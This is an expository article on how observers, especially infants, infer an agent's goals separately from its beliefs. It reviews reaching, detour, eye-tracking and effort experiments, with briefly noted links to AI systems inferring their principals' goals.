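# Inferring another agent's goals from its actions, as distinct from its beliefs

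## What separates a person's goal from a person's belief

Goal attribution means treating an observed action as directed at a particular goal and expecting the agent's later actions to fit that goal. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. When a man pats his pockets at his front door, for example, his neighbour supposes that he wants his keys. Psychologists count goal attribution as part of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states such as wanting, knowing and believing to oneself and to others. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), where they described showing an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor struggling with problems. They called the ability a theory because an observer can't see mental states directly, but infers them and uses them to make predictions.

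To guess about the keys, the neighbour has to infer both what the man wants and what he thinks is in his pockets. These two inferences are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

### The terms

An *agent* is anything that acts, such as a person, a puppet, a shape in a cartoon or a computer program. The agent's *goal* is the object it acts to obtain or the outcome it acts to bring about. Its *belief* is what it takes to be true, whether or not it is. A *preference* is an agent's lasting ranking of possible goals, and it predicts what the agent will pursue when it has a choice. A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, and the system has to infer its principal's goals much as people infer one another's.

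Psychologists and philosophers often use "desire" for both goals and preferences. In either sense, a desire is for something specific. Wellman and Woolley (1990), in *From simple desires to ordinary beliefs*, contrast wanting an apple with being hungry. A banana would satisfy hunger but not the desire for an apple.

A person's goal can differ from their preference because the goal also depends on what they believe. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of pedestrians in which each walker has fixed preferences among 24 places and a list of the places it believes are open. For each outing, the program picks a kind of activity according to the walker's preferences, removes the places of that kind that the walker believes are closed, and chooses a destination from the rest. A walker that likes one café best but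 believes it is closed therefore heads for another. The second café is its goal for that outing, and an observer who mistook that goal for a lasting preference would be wrong about which café the walker likes best.

### One action, several explanations

A woman walks to a kitchen cupboard. She may want tea and believe it is in there. She may want biscuits and believe they are in there, though her son finished them last night. Or she may be about to go shopping, have no belief about what is in the cupboard, and want to find out. Her walk is the same in all three cases.

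An action depends on both a goal and a belief, so several goal-belief pairs can explain the same action. Knowing one narrows down the other. If someone walking to a cupboard thinks it holds only tea, she is probably not going there for biscuits. Seeing more of what she does also helps. Suppose the cupboard does hold only tea, and she opens it, shuts it and starts searching the drawers. Wanting tea now explains her actions poorly and wanting biscuits explains them better, though she might still be making a shopping list. Doering and colleagues state more generally that any finite stretch of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states.

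Some philosophers define desire partly in terms of belief. The simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics point out that this theory implies that a woman who is disposed to stutter desires to stutter. The usual revision is that someone who desires a thing is disposed to take whatever actions she *believes* are likely to bring it about. Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure or to seeing something as good, and the dispute is unresolved. The link to action is enough for the study of goal attribution, and on the revised theory, inferring a desire from an action requires an assumption about the agent's beliefs.

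### Three ways to deal with the belief

An experimenter who wants to ask about goals has to do something about belief, and there are three usual ways of doing it.

The simplest way to separate a goal from a belief is to put everything in plain view of the agent. If two toys stand on an open table, the observer can assume that the agent knows where both are, so which one it reaches for depends on its goal. Mathematical models can do the same. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with an observer who infers a goal and a belief jointly, then sets the agent's belief equal to the true state of the world, so only the goal is left to infer. However, an observer with no concept of belief can do perfectly well on this kind of test.

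Another way to separate goals from beliefs is to state what the agent believes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed people a map on which someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café, when a shorter one would have led past a doughnut shop. In the first experiment, the 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and had seen two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café. They gave their highest ratings to the explanation that the walker was avoiding temptation. In the second experiment, a noodle shop on the map was closed, and participants weren't told whether the walker knew, so the walker might instead have set out for noodles and found the shop shut. In the researchers' model, the route is good evidence of a taste for noodles if the walker firmly believed the noodle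 shop was open, but otherwise it is no evidence about noodles either way.

The third way is to leave both unknown and have the observer infer them at once. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, did this with animated scenes of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck from his door. He walks past it and round a building to where he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back, and goes to the Korean one. Sixteen people judged that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected the Mexican truck to be in the far spot. The thing that he wanted most appears nowhere in the scene. An observer who assumed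 that he knew where all the trucks were could not explain the detour, and when Baker and colleagues built a model with that assumption, it failed to reproduce people's judgements. (How such a model turns a path into probabilities is a matter for Bayesian inverse planning, which works backwards from an action to the goal that would have made it sensible.)

Infant experiments, computer models and video benchmarks differ in which of these they use. A high score on a test with everything in view does not show how well the same observer would do on the case of the student and his trucks.

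### Why a question about a goal is not like a question about a belief

A true belief matches the surroundings, so an observer can get it right by looking at the surroundings and ignoring the believer. Wellman and Woolley give the example of a child who knows that Jill wants an object and can see that the object is in the kitchen. The child can predict that Jill will look in the kitchen by relying on their own knowledge of where the object is, without assuming that Jill knows anything.

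For this reason the classic test uses a false belief. In the version from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it when she returns. A child who points to the basket passes, while one who points to the box has reported where the marble really is.

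A belief about where the marble is can be checked against its real location, but no such fact makes a goal true or false. A full inventory of the woman's kitchen would list things she might want without showing which one she does want. Nor can an experimenter give her a "false goal". Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. According to *Direction of Fit* (2013), a belief has to fit the world, whereas a desire requires the world to fit the mind. If the biscuits are gone, the woman's belief that they are in the cupboard is mistaken, but her wish for them is only unsatisfied.

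In tests of goal understanding, the closest equivalent to a false belief is a goal that differs from the observer's own. Wellman and Woolley tested 20 children of about three on desires and beliefs that differed from their own. In the desire stories, the character wanted the opposite of what the child would have chosen, such as playing with puzzles indoors instead of sand outside. In the belief stories, the child guessed where a lost puppy was, then heard that the character thought it was in the other place. The children predicted the character's action correctly 93% of the time in the desire stories and 73% of the time in the belief stories. Nine children got every desire story right but made mistakes on the belief stories, and only one did the reverse.

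So at least young children can have one of the two abilities without the other, and a score for one doesn't reliably measure the other. For the same reason, it is risky to conclude from an AI system's scores on belief tests that it distinguishes its principal's goals from its own. However, the children in the experiment were told what the character wanted. They showed only that they could predict an action from someone else's goal, which is easier than inferring the goal from the action.

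### Three wrong answers that can look right

An observer who has not worked out the goal will usually still answer something, and the answer may be correct by accident.

An observer can predict what a person will do without inferring her goal, by learning a place or a movement. If a woman has gone to the left-hand cupboard three mornings running and taken out the tea each time, someone who has registered only that she goes left will predict the fourth morning as well as someone who has understood that she wants tea. To tell these observers apart, the experimenter has to move the tea to the right-hand cupboard while the woman watches. If she doesn't see the move, she will still believe the tea is on the left, and both observers will predict that she goes there. Baker and colleagues describe the more general worry as a "cue-based" account of mind-reading, in which observers associate certain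 motions with certain mental states without understanding how wanting leads to acting.

Another mistake is to infer the goal from the outcome or from the state of the world. An observer might conclude that the woman wanted tea because she came away with tea, or assume that anybody would want the cake on the counter. Wellman and Woolley compare the objects in the second case to magnets that pull in whoever passes. They tested for both mistakes by telling pairs of stories to 16 two-year-olds (one or two had just turned three). In one story Sam is looking for his rabbit and finds a dog, and in the other Johnny is looking for his dog and finds a dog. A child who judges by the outcome, or by how appealing dogs are, will give the same answer for both boys. The children usually distinguished between the boys, answering correctly for both in 22 of 32 pairs when asked whether the boy would go on searching,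 and in 23 of 32 when asked whether he was happy or sad.

The last mistake is *goal projection*, which is answering a question about someone else's goal with one's own goal or preference. Wellman and Woolley raised it as an objection to their own stories about Sam and Johnny. A child who hears that John wants a dog may come to want the dog too. If asked whether John will keep searching, this child can answer correctly by reporting what he would do himself. Wellman and Woolley wrote the stories about sand and puzzles to rule this out. A *matched item* is a test question on which the other agent's goal is the same as the observer's, and a *conflict item* is one on which the two goals differ. Goal projection gives the right answer to every matched item, so only conflict items can expose it.

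### Looking time and chance

Infants cannot answer questions, so most of what psychologists know about goal attribution in the first year of life comes from the *violation-of-expectation method*. The experimenter shows an infant one outcome that fits an expectation and one that breaks it, and times how long the infant looks at each. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace the method to a 1985 experiment by Baillargeon and others. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they grew bored with it. The experimenters then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen swung through the full half-circle than when it stopped at the box, even though they had already seen the full swing many times. The difference disappeared when the box was out of the screen's way. Liu,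 Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, note that infants also tend to look longer when an agent changes its goal or takes an inefficient route. For a neural network, researchers can measure prediction error instead of looking time.

Longer looking is indirect evidence, since an infant may stare at an event only because it is new or eye-catching. Margoni and colleagues, who defend the method, accept that a looking-time difference proves little until the experimenter has ruled out such explanations. Experimenters do this with control conditions, like the one with the box moved aside.

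When the observer does give answers, we compare the score with *chance level*, the score that random guessing would earn. Chance level is 50% for a question with two possible answers, and it falls when a point requires several right answers. Someone guessing at three two-way questions gets all three right one time in eight. Among Wellman and Woolley's 20 children, guessing would have produced two or three perfect scores on the desire stories, but 17 children had perfect scores. For the pairs about Sam and Johnny, chance level is one in four, or 8 pairs out of 32.

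## Infants who watch a hand reach for one of two toys

A nine-month-old sits facing a small stage with two toys on it, say a bear on the left and a ball on the right. A hand comes out, grasps the bear and stops there. The infant sees this repeatedly, until it gets bored and looks away quickly. The experimenter then swaps the toys. In some of the trials that follow, the hand reaches to the right for the first time and grasps the bear, and in the others it reaches to the left as before and grasps the ball.

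The psychologist Amanda Woodward published this experiment in 1998. The nine-month-olds she tested looked longer when the hand grasped the ball. Other researchers have since used the procedure widely, as Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) describe in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests neural networks on a version of it.

### What the swap separates

Swapping the toys' positions helps distinguish an infant who thinks "she wants the bear" from one who thinks "she goes to the left". In each test trial after the swap, the hand either takes a new path to the same toy or the old path to the other toy. An infant who had registered only the movement should look longer when the hand takes the new path. Looking longer when the hand reaches for the other toy suggests that the infant had registered which toy the hand was after.

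The person reaching can see both toys, so the infant doesn't need to work out what she believes. The infant's own preference between the toys shouldn't matter much either, because experimenters usually vary which toy the hand takes and which side it starts on.

Infants might instead look longer because a hand draws attention to whatever it touches, which makes the other toy seem new when the hand touches it. If so, any object that touched the toy should have the same effect. To test this, Woodward showed some nine-month-olds an inanimate object, about the size of the arm, that moved in and touched the toy. These infants did not look longer when the object went to the other toy. In a further study, she found that the effect of the human grasp did not come from the hand covering part of the toy. Six-month-olds responded to the human grasp as the nine-month-olds had, but they did not respond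 this way to an inanimate object with finger-like parts that closed around the toy. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern with the hand.

It is less clear what features a moving thing must have for infants to attribute a goal to it. Guajardo and Woodward (2004), in *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, found the effect at seven and twelve months with a bare hand but not with a gloved one, which suggests that infants respond to the familiar look of human hands. However, Luo and Baillargeon (2005) reported in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* that five-month-olds attribute goals to a box that moves by itself, though infants can't have much experience of boxes that pursue goals. Perhaps infants attribute goals to whatever they take to be an agent, and a self-propelled box may give them better evidence of agency than a gloved hand with no person in sight.

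Swapping the toys also doesn't show whether infants see the person as wanting the bear or avoiding the ball. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that researchers have usually assumed the first, although the person would reach for the bear, wherever it stands, in either case. To tell the two interpretations apart, an experimenter has to replace the ball with another toy. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, cite a study that made this kind of change. Infants watched an agent reach for the same object while the objects beside it kept changing, and they expected the agent to keep reaching for it even when it stood next to a new object. Infants who had learned only that the agent disliked the earlier objects would have had no reason to expect this.

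### Before infants can reach

Results with infants younger than five months are mixed. Infants start to reach for things between about three and five months, which is why many researchers suspect that they learn the purpose of a reach by reaching for things themselves.

The best-known evidence is an experiment with "sticky mittens", which Robson and Kuhlmeier describe. The experimenters put Velcro mittens on three-month-olds, who could then pick up Velcro-covered toys without grasping them. Afterwards the infants watched the swap test with an actor who wore the same kind of mitten. They expected her to keep reaching for the same toy, while infants without the practice did not. Another study found that watching someone else use the mittens did not produce this expectation.

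The mitten experiments show that practice helps, but infants may not always need it. They attribute goals to self-propelled boxes and, according to Robson and Kuhlmeier, even to actions that no human body could perform. Woo (2023) argues in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that infants can work out the goal of a reach they cannot yet make. A three-month-old who fails the standard test may understand that people go after things but not know that touching a toy is usually the first step towards doing something with it.

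### Whose goal it is

Buresh and Woodward (2007), in *Infants track action goals within and across agents*, tested whether infants tie a goal to the person who showed it. An infant who had learned only that hands go with bears would expect any hand to go to the bear. According to the later paper *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, 13-month-olds met two actors who looked noticeably different, then watched one of them repeatedly go for the same object until the infants were bored. In the test trials, some infants saw that actor and others saw the second one.

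Infants who saw the same actor looked longer when she reached for the new object, while those who saw the other actor looked equally long whichever object she reached for. We would expect this if infants treat a goal as belonging to a particular person, since the second actor had given no sign of what she wanted. The change of actor may instead have interested the infants so much that they ignored which object she reached for, but this is less likely because they had already met both actors.

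The result also bears on goal projection. Like the child who hears that John wants a dog, an infant who keeps seeing a hand take the bear may come to want the bear too. *Seven-Month-Old Infants Selectively Reproduce the Goals of Animate But Not Inanimate Agents* (Mahajan and Woodward, 2009) offers some support for this, reporting that infants' own actions follow the goals of the people they watch. But an infant who projected its new wish onto others would also project it onto the second actor, and Buresh and Woodward's infants did not. This argument covers only 13-month-olds and relies on a null result. None of these experiments tests an actor whose goal conflicts with something the infant already wants.

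Infants seem to treat beliefs differently from goals. The later paper found, as its title states, that infants do carry beliefs over from one person to another.

### One toy, or one toy that the agent can see

Suppose the bear stands alone on the stage, and the hand reaches for it repeatedly. The experimenter then moves the bear to the other side and puts a ball in its old place. Most adults would probably guess that the hand will reach for the bear again, but infants seem to have no expectation either way.

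Luo and Baillargeon first reported this, using a self-propelled box that approached a single object. Hernik and Southgate list later studies that found the same in infants aged 3.5 to 12.5 months, with both human and non-human agents. They also found it in their own control group, in which 16 nine-month-olds saw an animated block take a roundabout route to a lone object. When a second object appeared, the infants looked for an average of 5.1 seconds if the block went to the new object and 6.0 seconds if it went to the old one. The difference was not statistically significant, and only seven of the 16 looked longer when the block went to the new object.

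This is puzzling because repeatedly pursuing one thing seems like a clear case of having a goal. The usual explanation is that the infant hasn't seen the person choose between toys. Reaching for a lone bear shows that she would rather have the bear than do nothing, but not whether she prefers it to a ball. On this account the infant does attribute a goal, and lacks only the evidence of a preference it needs to predict what the person will do when a ball appears. Hernik and Southgate disagree, because infants did expect the block to stick with a lone object if it had first gone round a wall to reach it.

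In another version of the experiment, the infant can see two toys from the start, but the person reaching can see only one of them and reaches for it repeatedly. When she can later see both toys, infants again have no expectation about which one she will take. *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* credits this line of work to Luo and Baillargeon, who tested 12.5-month-olds, and to Luo and Johnson, who tested six-month-olds.

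The hidden-toy test is more informative than the lone-toy test. In both the hidden-toy test and the standard test, the infant sees two toys and watches a hand take one. An infant who relied on its own view would see a choice in both cases and form the same expectation. Infants form this expectation only when the agent could see both toys, so they appear to take her view into account when they interpret her reach.

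This doesn't mean infants understand beliefs. The person in this experiment lacks information about the second toy, but she isn't mistaken about anything. An infant could be following a simple rule, such as ignoring any object that is out of the person's sight.

### The rich reading and the lean reading

Skerry and Spelke (2014) describe two views of how infants understand actions. On the rich view, infants apply abstract principles to identify an agent's goal and anticipate what the agent will do, using the outcome of the action, its path, the obstacles in the way and what the agent can see. Woodward, Sommerville and colleagues (2009), in *The emergence of intention attribution in infancy*, likewise hold that infants represent actions as directed at goals and objects of attention, not as purely physical motions. On the lean view, infants need only general-purpose learning, which picks up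 associations and statistical regularities among the things they see and the movements they make, and involves no concept of a goal.

The experiments with one toy are some of the best evidence for the rich reading. If infants merely associated the hand with the bear, seeing it grasp a bear on its own should create at least as strong an association as seeing it grasp a bear beside a ball. The ball would also be new at test, which should make a reach for it even more interesting. Simple association therefore predicts that infants will look longer when the hand reaches for the new toy. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* reports that they typically don't if they have only seen the hand grasp one object in isolation. The hidden-toy version is even harder to explain by association, because the infant has seen both toys throughout.

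The weakness of this argument is that it depends on infants failing to show a difference. A group of 16 infants may fail to show one because they have no expectation, or because looking times vary so much between infants that a real difference goes undetected. A null result is stronger evidence when a similar group does show the effect and the researchers compare the two groups directly. Hernik and Southgate compared their wall and no-wall groups this way and found a significant difference.

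The glove and mitten results give the lean reading some support. If infants applied an abstract principle about agents, it is a little surprising that a glove would stop them from doing so, or that a few minutes with Velcro mittens would matter so much. Defenders of the rich reading can reply that infants still have to learn which things are agents and which movements are attempts to get something. The strongest evidence for the lean reading comes from experiments that record where infants look before the action is finished.

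### Do infants look ahead to the toy or to the place?

Looking-time experiments measure how an infant responds to a completed action. With an eye tracker, researchers can also see whether the infant looks at the target before the hand gets there. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* reports that infants first look ahead in this way at about seven months, when they watch human hands perform familiar actions. But if the hand always goes to the same object in the same place, an infant can look ahead correctly by learning the path.

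Cannon and Woodward (2012) tracked 11-month-olds' gaze during a video in which a hand repeatedly grasped one of two objects. The objects then changed places, and the hand moved in but stopped before turning towards either. The infants tended to look at the object it had grasped before, now in its new place, which suggests that they were predicting the reach from its goal.

Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to reproduce this in two laboratories and to find out why an earlier study with an animated fish had found that infants looked towards the old place instead. In the first laboratory, they started with the fish videos and changed them step by step over five experiments until they matched Cannon and Woodward's as closely as possible. All 144 infants were about 12 months old. The table shows where the infants looked when the agent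 had disappeared or stopped short after the swap.

| Experiment | What the infants watched | Infants | Looks to the old place | Looks to the old object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A fish that passed behind a screen | 24 | 51 | 28 |
| 2 | A fish in view throughout | 24 | 47 | 37 |
| 3 | A human hand with similar timing to the fish | 32 | 65 | 45 |
| 4 | A human hand with Cannon and Woodward's timing | 32 | 83 | 36 |
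| 5 | A newly filmed copy of Cannon and Woodward's video | 32 | 66 | 44 |

The infants looked more often at the old place in every experiment, and it drew about 62% of all the looks in the table. They were also paying attention, because before the swap they looked ahead to the correct object more often than to the other one in all five experiments. In the second laboratory, 34 infants aged 11 months watched both a hand and an animated pig, and again they did not anticipate the goal.

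Ganglmayer and colleagues conclude that infants anticipate paths and not goals. Experiment 5, their direct replication of Cannon and Woodward's study, gives good reason to doubt that infants of this age predict from the goal, but weaker reason to think that they predict from the path. When they compared each infant's looks to the old place with its looks to the old object, they found a significant preference for the place only in experiments 1 and 4. In experiment 5, 60% of looks went to the old place, but this comparison was not significant, and the infants were at chance when scored by Cannon and Woodward's own method. The total count, 66 looks to the old place against 44 to the old object, did reach significance, but that test treats several looks from one infant as if they came from different infants. FORRT's page on *Infants generate goal-based action predictions*, part of an online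 atlas of replications, lists only this attempt to repeat the study and records it as failed.

Other evidence on anticipation is mixed. Applin and Kibbe (2019) cite work suggesting that infants as young as six months may predict goal-related actions. Ganglmayer and colleagues mention a study in which eight-month-olds anticipated the goal, but only after they had practised reaching themselves. In related research, two-year-olds favoured neither the goal nor the old location. In the study with the fish, only three-year-olds and adults reliably looked towards the goal.

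The eye-tracking measure also has problems. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds on a well-known belief task that also relies on looking ahead. Only about half of them looked to where the agent was about to act, even when they didn't need to consider her beliefs. A child who doesn't look ahead in such a task may still understand the action. This is a less convincing explanation for the errors of Ganglmayer and colleagues' infants, who did look ahead, and did so correctly until the objects changed places.

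The two measures can give different results even within one experiment. Daum and others (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, recorded both from nine-month-olds who watched a non-human agent. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the new object, as Woodward's infants had. But on the first test trial, before the agent reappeared, they tended to look toward the old location.

Neither reading easily explains this. If infants only learned the path, they should have looked longer when the agent took a new one. If they expected the agent to pursue its goal, they should have looked ahead to the old object. Perhaps infants can match a finished action to an earlier goal before they can use the goal to predict an action under time pressure. This fits a finding by Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014), described by Ganglmayer and colleagues, that 15-month-olds took longer to start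 looking towards the goal than towards the old place.

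## Infants who watch detours and failed attempts

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, criticizes the experiment in which the toys swap places on the grounds that an infant who sees a hand reach straight for a bear can link the two without understanding that the reach is a way of getting the bear. Someone who understands what an action is for also knows when it would be pointless. For example, we expect a man who wants wine to uncork a bottle, but not if his glass is already full. An experimenter can test whether infants have this kind of understanding by making an action unnecessary and seeing whether they still expect it.

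### A jump over nothing

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used a simple cartoon in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. A small circle approached a large one, jumped over a rectangle that stood between them, and stopped beside the large circle. Twelve-month-olds watched this repeatedly until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. In some test trials, the small circle went straight to the large one, which it had never done before. In the others, it jumped as before, although nothing was in its way.

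The infants looked longer at the jump. They had already seen that movement many times, so its novelty can't explain the result. They seem to have expected the circle to take the direct route once the way was clear.

To test whether a jump over nothing is simply more interesting to watch, the experimenters showed other infants the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, so the jump was needless from the start. These infants did not look longer at the jump when they saw the two test events. Csibra, who worked on the original study, reports that the results of both conditions were later replicated with nine-month-olds.

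He also describes a version with human hands. Twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. The toys then changed boxes, and the infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before. For other infants, the toys stood in front of the boxes, so touching a box did not help the hand get a toy. These infants had no particular expectation about which box the hand would touch.

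The sticky-mittens experiment seemed to support the view that infants learn what actions are for by performing them. Woo considers it a problem for this view that no 12-month-old has ever jumped over a barrier.

### Goals without beliefs

Gergely and colleagues first described these infants as taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to a rational agent. Two of them, Csibra and Gergely, soon made the more modest proposal that infants begin with a *teleological* stance, explaining an action by the end it serves (*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, 1998).

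On this account, an infant relates the action to its end state and to the physical constraints on the agent. The infant treats the end state as the goal only if the action looks like the best way to reach it under those constraints. The jump meets this condition when the rectangle is in the way, but not when the rectangle is behind the circle.

The infant doesn't have to attribute any of this to the circle's mind. Whether the rectangle blocks the way is a fact about the scene, and the goal is a future state of the world that the infant itself imagines. Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with the old joke about why the chicken crossed the road. The answer "to get to the other side" gives a goal without mentioning the chicken's mind, while "because it wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken.

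An infant who knows two of the three elements should be able to work out the third. In the jumping experiment, infants used the goal and the constraints to predict the action. Csibra describes two further experiments in which 12-month-olds inferred the goal and the constraints.

One experiment tested whether infants could infer a goal they hadn't seen achieved. A small ball passed through a narrow gap between two barriers, and a bigger ball took a detour around the barriers and followed it off the screen. The infants never saw the bigger ball catch up. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the bigger ball still took the detour. Another group saw what happened further along, where the small ball had stopped. These infants looked longer if the bigger ball went past the small ball than if it stopped beside it.

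In the other experiment, the infants had to infer an unseen obstacle. They watched a ball jump on its way to another ball while a screen hid the space beneath the jump. When the screen went away, they looked longer if the space was empty than if it held an obstacle. The ball could physically have jumped over empty space, but the jump would have served no purpose.

These results could be described more simply as showing that infants expect things to take the shortest path. Csibra and Gergely argue in *Teleological understanding of actions* that this expectation already involves an end point, because a path is short or long only in relation to where it leads. Infants also consider more than length. They treat an action with fewer steps as more efficient, and they don't always expect an agent to take a short route that requires squeezing through a narrow opening.

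Their sense of what a body can do is still rough, however. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe a study in which infants of six to eight months watched an arm reach for an object with an obstacle in the way. They looked longer when the arm moved other objects unnecessarily than when it bent around the obstacle in a way no real arm could.

### The dispute over belief

Some psychologists have criticized the account for assuming that infants understand too much, and others for assuming that they understand too little.

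Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, reply to the original claim about the intentional stance. They accept that the infants attributed a goal to the circle but see no evidence that the infants attributed beliefs or rationality to it. In their view, a pursuer that turns left when its target does needs only to perceive the target's change of direction. They also object that if an agent must be rational to have a goal, there can be no irrational agents with goals. And they doubt that anyone can say in advance which odd routes infants will accept, for example whether they will accept a ball that clears a hill by more than it needs to or turns somersaults on the way over.

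The teleological account avoids the objection about belief, since it leaves belief out. It still makes efficiency a condition of having a goal, so the objection about odd routes remains.

Mentalists, by contrast, think that infants attribute desires and beliefs. On their view, "it jumps to get to the other circle" is short for "it wants to get there and thinks the rectangle is in the way". Alternatively, infants may understand beliefs but usually not work them out, because most beliefs are true. Csibra and Gergely concede that their results are compatible with this, since any beliefs the circle had would be true and both views therefore make the same predictions.

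To separate the two views, an experimenter needs an agent with a false belief. Suppose someone removes the rectangle in view of the infant but not of the circle. An infant who considers only the real layout should expect the circle to go straight, while one who considers the circle's belief should expect it to jump. Expecting the jump would support the mentalist view of the original findings only if the infants were about as young as those in the jumping experiment.

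There is some evidence that young infants understand beliefs. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* cites many studies of children in their second year and a few of infants who cannot yet talk. In their later chapter, Csibra and Gergely accept that even seven-month-olds can attribute beliefs, but say it is unclear whether infants under one use those beliefs to judge an action's efficiency. Some of the evidence is also weak, because for children in their second year the chapter relies partly on the looking-ahead task that proved unreliable when Kampis and colleagues repeated it.

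Even a clear success on a false-belief task might not show that infants attribute beliefs. The philosopher Zawidzki argues that they could pass such tasks with an enhanced version of the teleological stance, without attributing anything that has the core properties of a belief.

Evidence from autism makes it less likely that understanding what an action is for and having a theory of mind are a single ability. If the first required the second, people who have trouble with theory of mind should also have trouble understanding what actions are for. In 1998 Csibra and Gergely predicted that autistic children, who often fail tests like the one with Sally's marble, would pass the jumping test. Csibra later cited studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as typical children do. These studies can't show which ability develops first in infancy. The teleological account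 is the simpler explanation of the jumping experiment itself, because nothing the infants did required them to consider a belief.

### A block that goes round a wall

The idea that infants look for efficiency also suggests an answer to the puzzle of the lone toy. Hernik and Southgate suspected that infants who see a hand reach for a lone bear do not attribute a goal at all. A straight path to a lone object involves no choice between objects and no adjustment to an obstacle, so it gives an infant little reason to think that the agent is after the object. The usual explanation is that these infants do attribute a goal but have no evidence of a preference.

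They tested this by adding an obstacle. Nine-month-olds watched an animated red block go round a brick wall to reach a single object. The wall varied in width between trials, and the block's path changed to match. The object then moved to the other side of the screen, and a new object took its old place. In the test trials, the block went round the wall to either the new object or the old one.

A second group saw the block take the same paths with no wall on the screen. A third group saw the same paths with a wall too short to require such a wide detour. Each group had 16 infants.

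| What stood in the way at first | Average looking time, block goes to new object | Average looking time, block goes to old object | Infants who looked longer at the new choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wall that made the detour necessary | 10.76 s | 7.38 s | 12 of 16 |
| Nothing | 5.10 s | 5.99 s | 7 of 16 |
| A wall too short to need the detour | 7.55 s | 9.72 s | 8 of 16 |

Only the infants who had seen a necessary detour looked significantly longer when the block went to the new object. The short wall did not produce this effect, though it should have if infants had seen the wall itself as a second object that the block rejected each time. This result also partly answers Premack and Premack's question about odd routes, since infants formed no expectation about a block that swung wider than it had to.

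The infants who saw the necessary detour had no evidence of the block's attitude toward the new object, yet they expected it to keep pursuing the old one. So infants don't need to see an agent choose between two particular objects before they can predict which it will pursue. It is less clear why seeing a direct approach to a lone object doesn't create this expectation. Hernik and Southgate think that when there are two toys, infants infer the person's goal from her choice of one over the other. They also suggest that identical reaches may not look purposeful. But variation alone can't be enough to create the expectation, because the block's path varied in all three groups.

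The groups were small, and the differences between the first group and each of the others were only just statistically significant. Csibra and Gergely's chapter cites another study in which 12-month-olds also inferred a goal from an efficient action and used it to predict a later choice between two objects.

A defender of the usual explanation could reply that the detour is evidence of preference. An agent that makes an effort to reach an object presumably values it, so the agent is more likely to pursue that object than an unfamiliar one. This reply works only if infants infer value from effort.

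### How much an agent wants something

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, found evidence that infants judge how much an agent values a goal by how much effort it will make to reach it. In their first experiment, an animated character could join each of two others, but a barrier fell in its path every time. It jumped a low barrier to reach one of them, say a square, but turned back at a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the other, a triangle, but turned back at a high one. The character then stood between the two on level ground, and the infants saw it go to one or the other.

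It had reached each of them equally often and had turned back equally often, so an infant who merely counted its visits would have no reason to expect either choice. Only the effort differed. Reaching the square was worth a low jump but not a medium one, while reaching the triangle was worth a medium jump. If the character acts sensibly, it must value the triangle more. (The general rule is that an agent chooses the action with the greatest reward minus cost, an idea that inverse planning turns into exact predictions.)

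The infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle. But a higher barrier also means a longer and faster jump, so the infants might have responded to the movement rather than the effort. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness in a second experiment and with gaps of different widths in a third. The jumps over the gaps all had the same height and duration.

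| Obstacle | Infants | Average looking time, less valued choice | Average looking time, more valued choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The difference was significant in all three experiments. The researchers predicted only that there would be a difference in the first experiment, but they predicted its direction in the other two. Because height, distance and speed changed from one experiment to the next, no single feature of the movement explains all three results. Infants of this age can't jump gaps or climb steep ramps, so they were not simply remembering how tiring these actions are.

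The experiments concern only physical effort. An agent can also show how much it wants something by taking a risk or planning hard, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants understand risk and mental effort. They also don't know whether infants think of physical effort as the tiredness people feel or as something closer to physical force.

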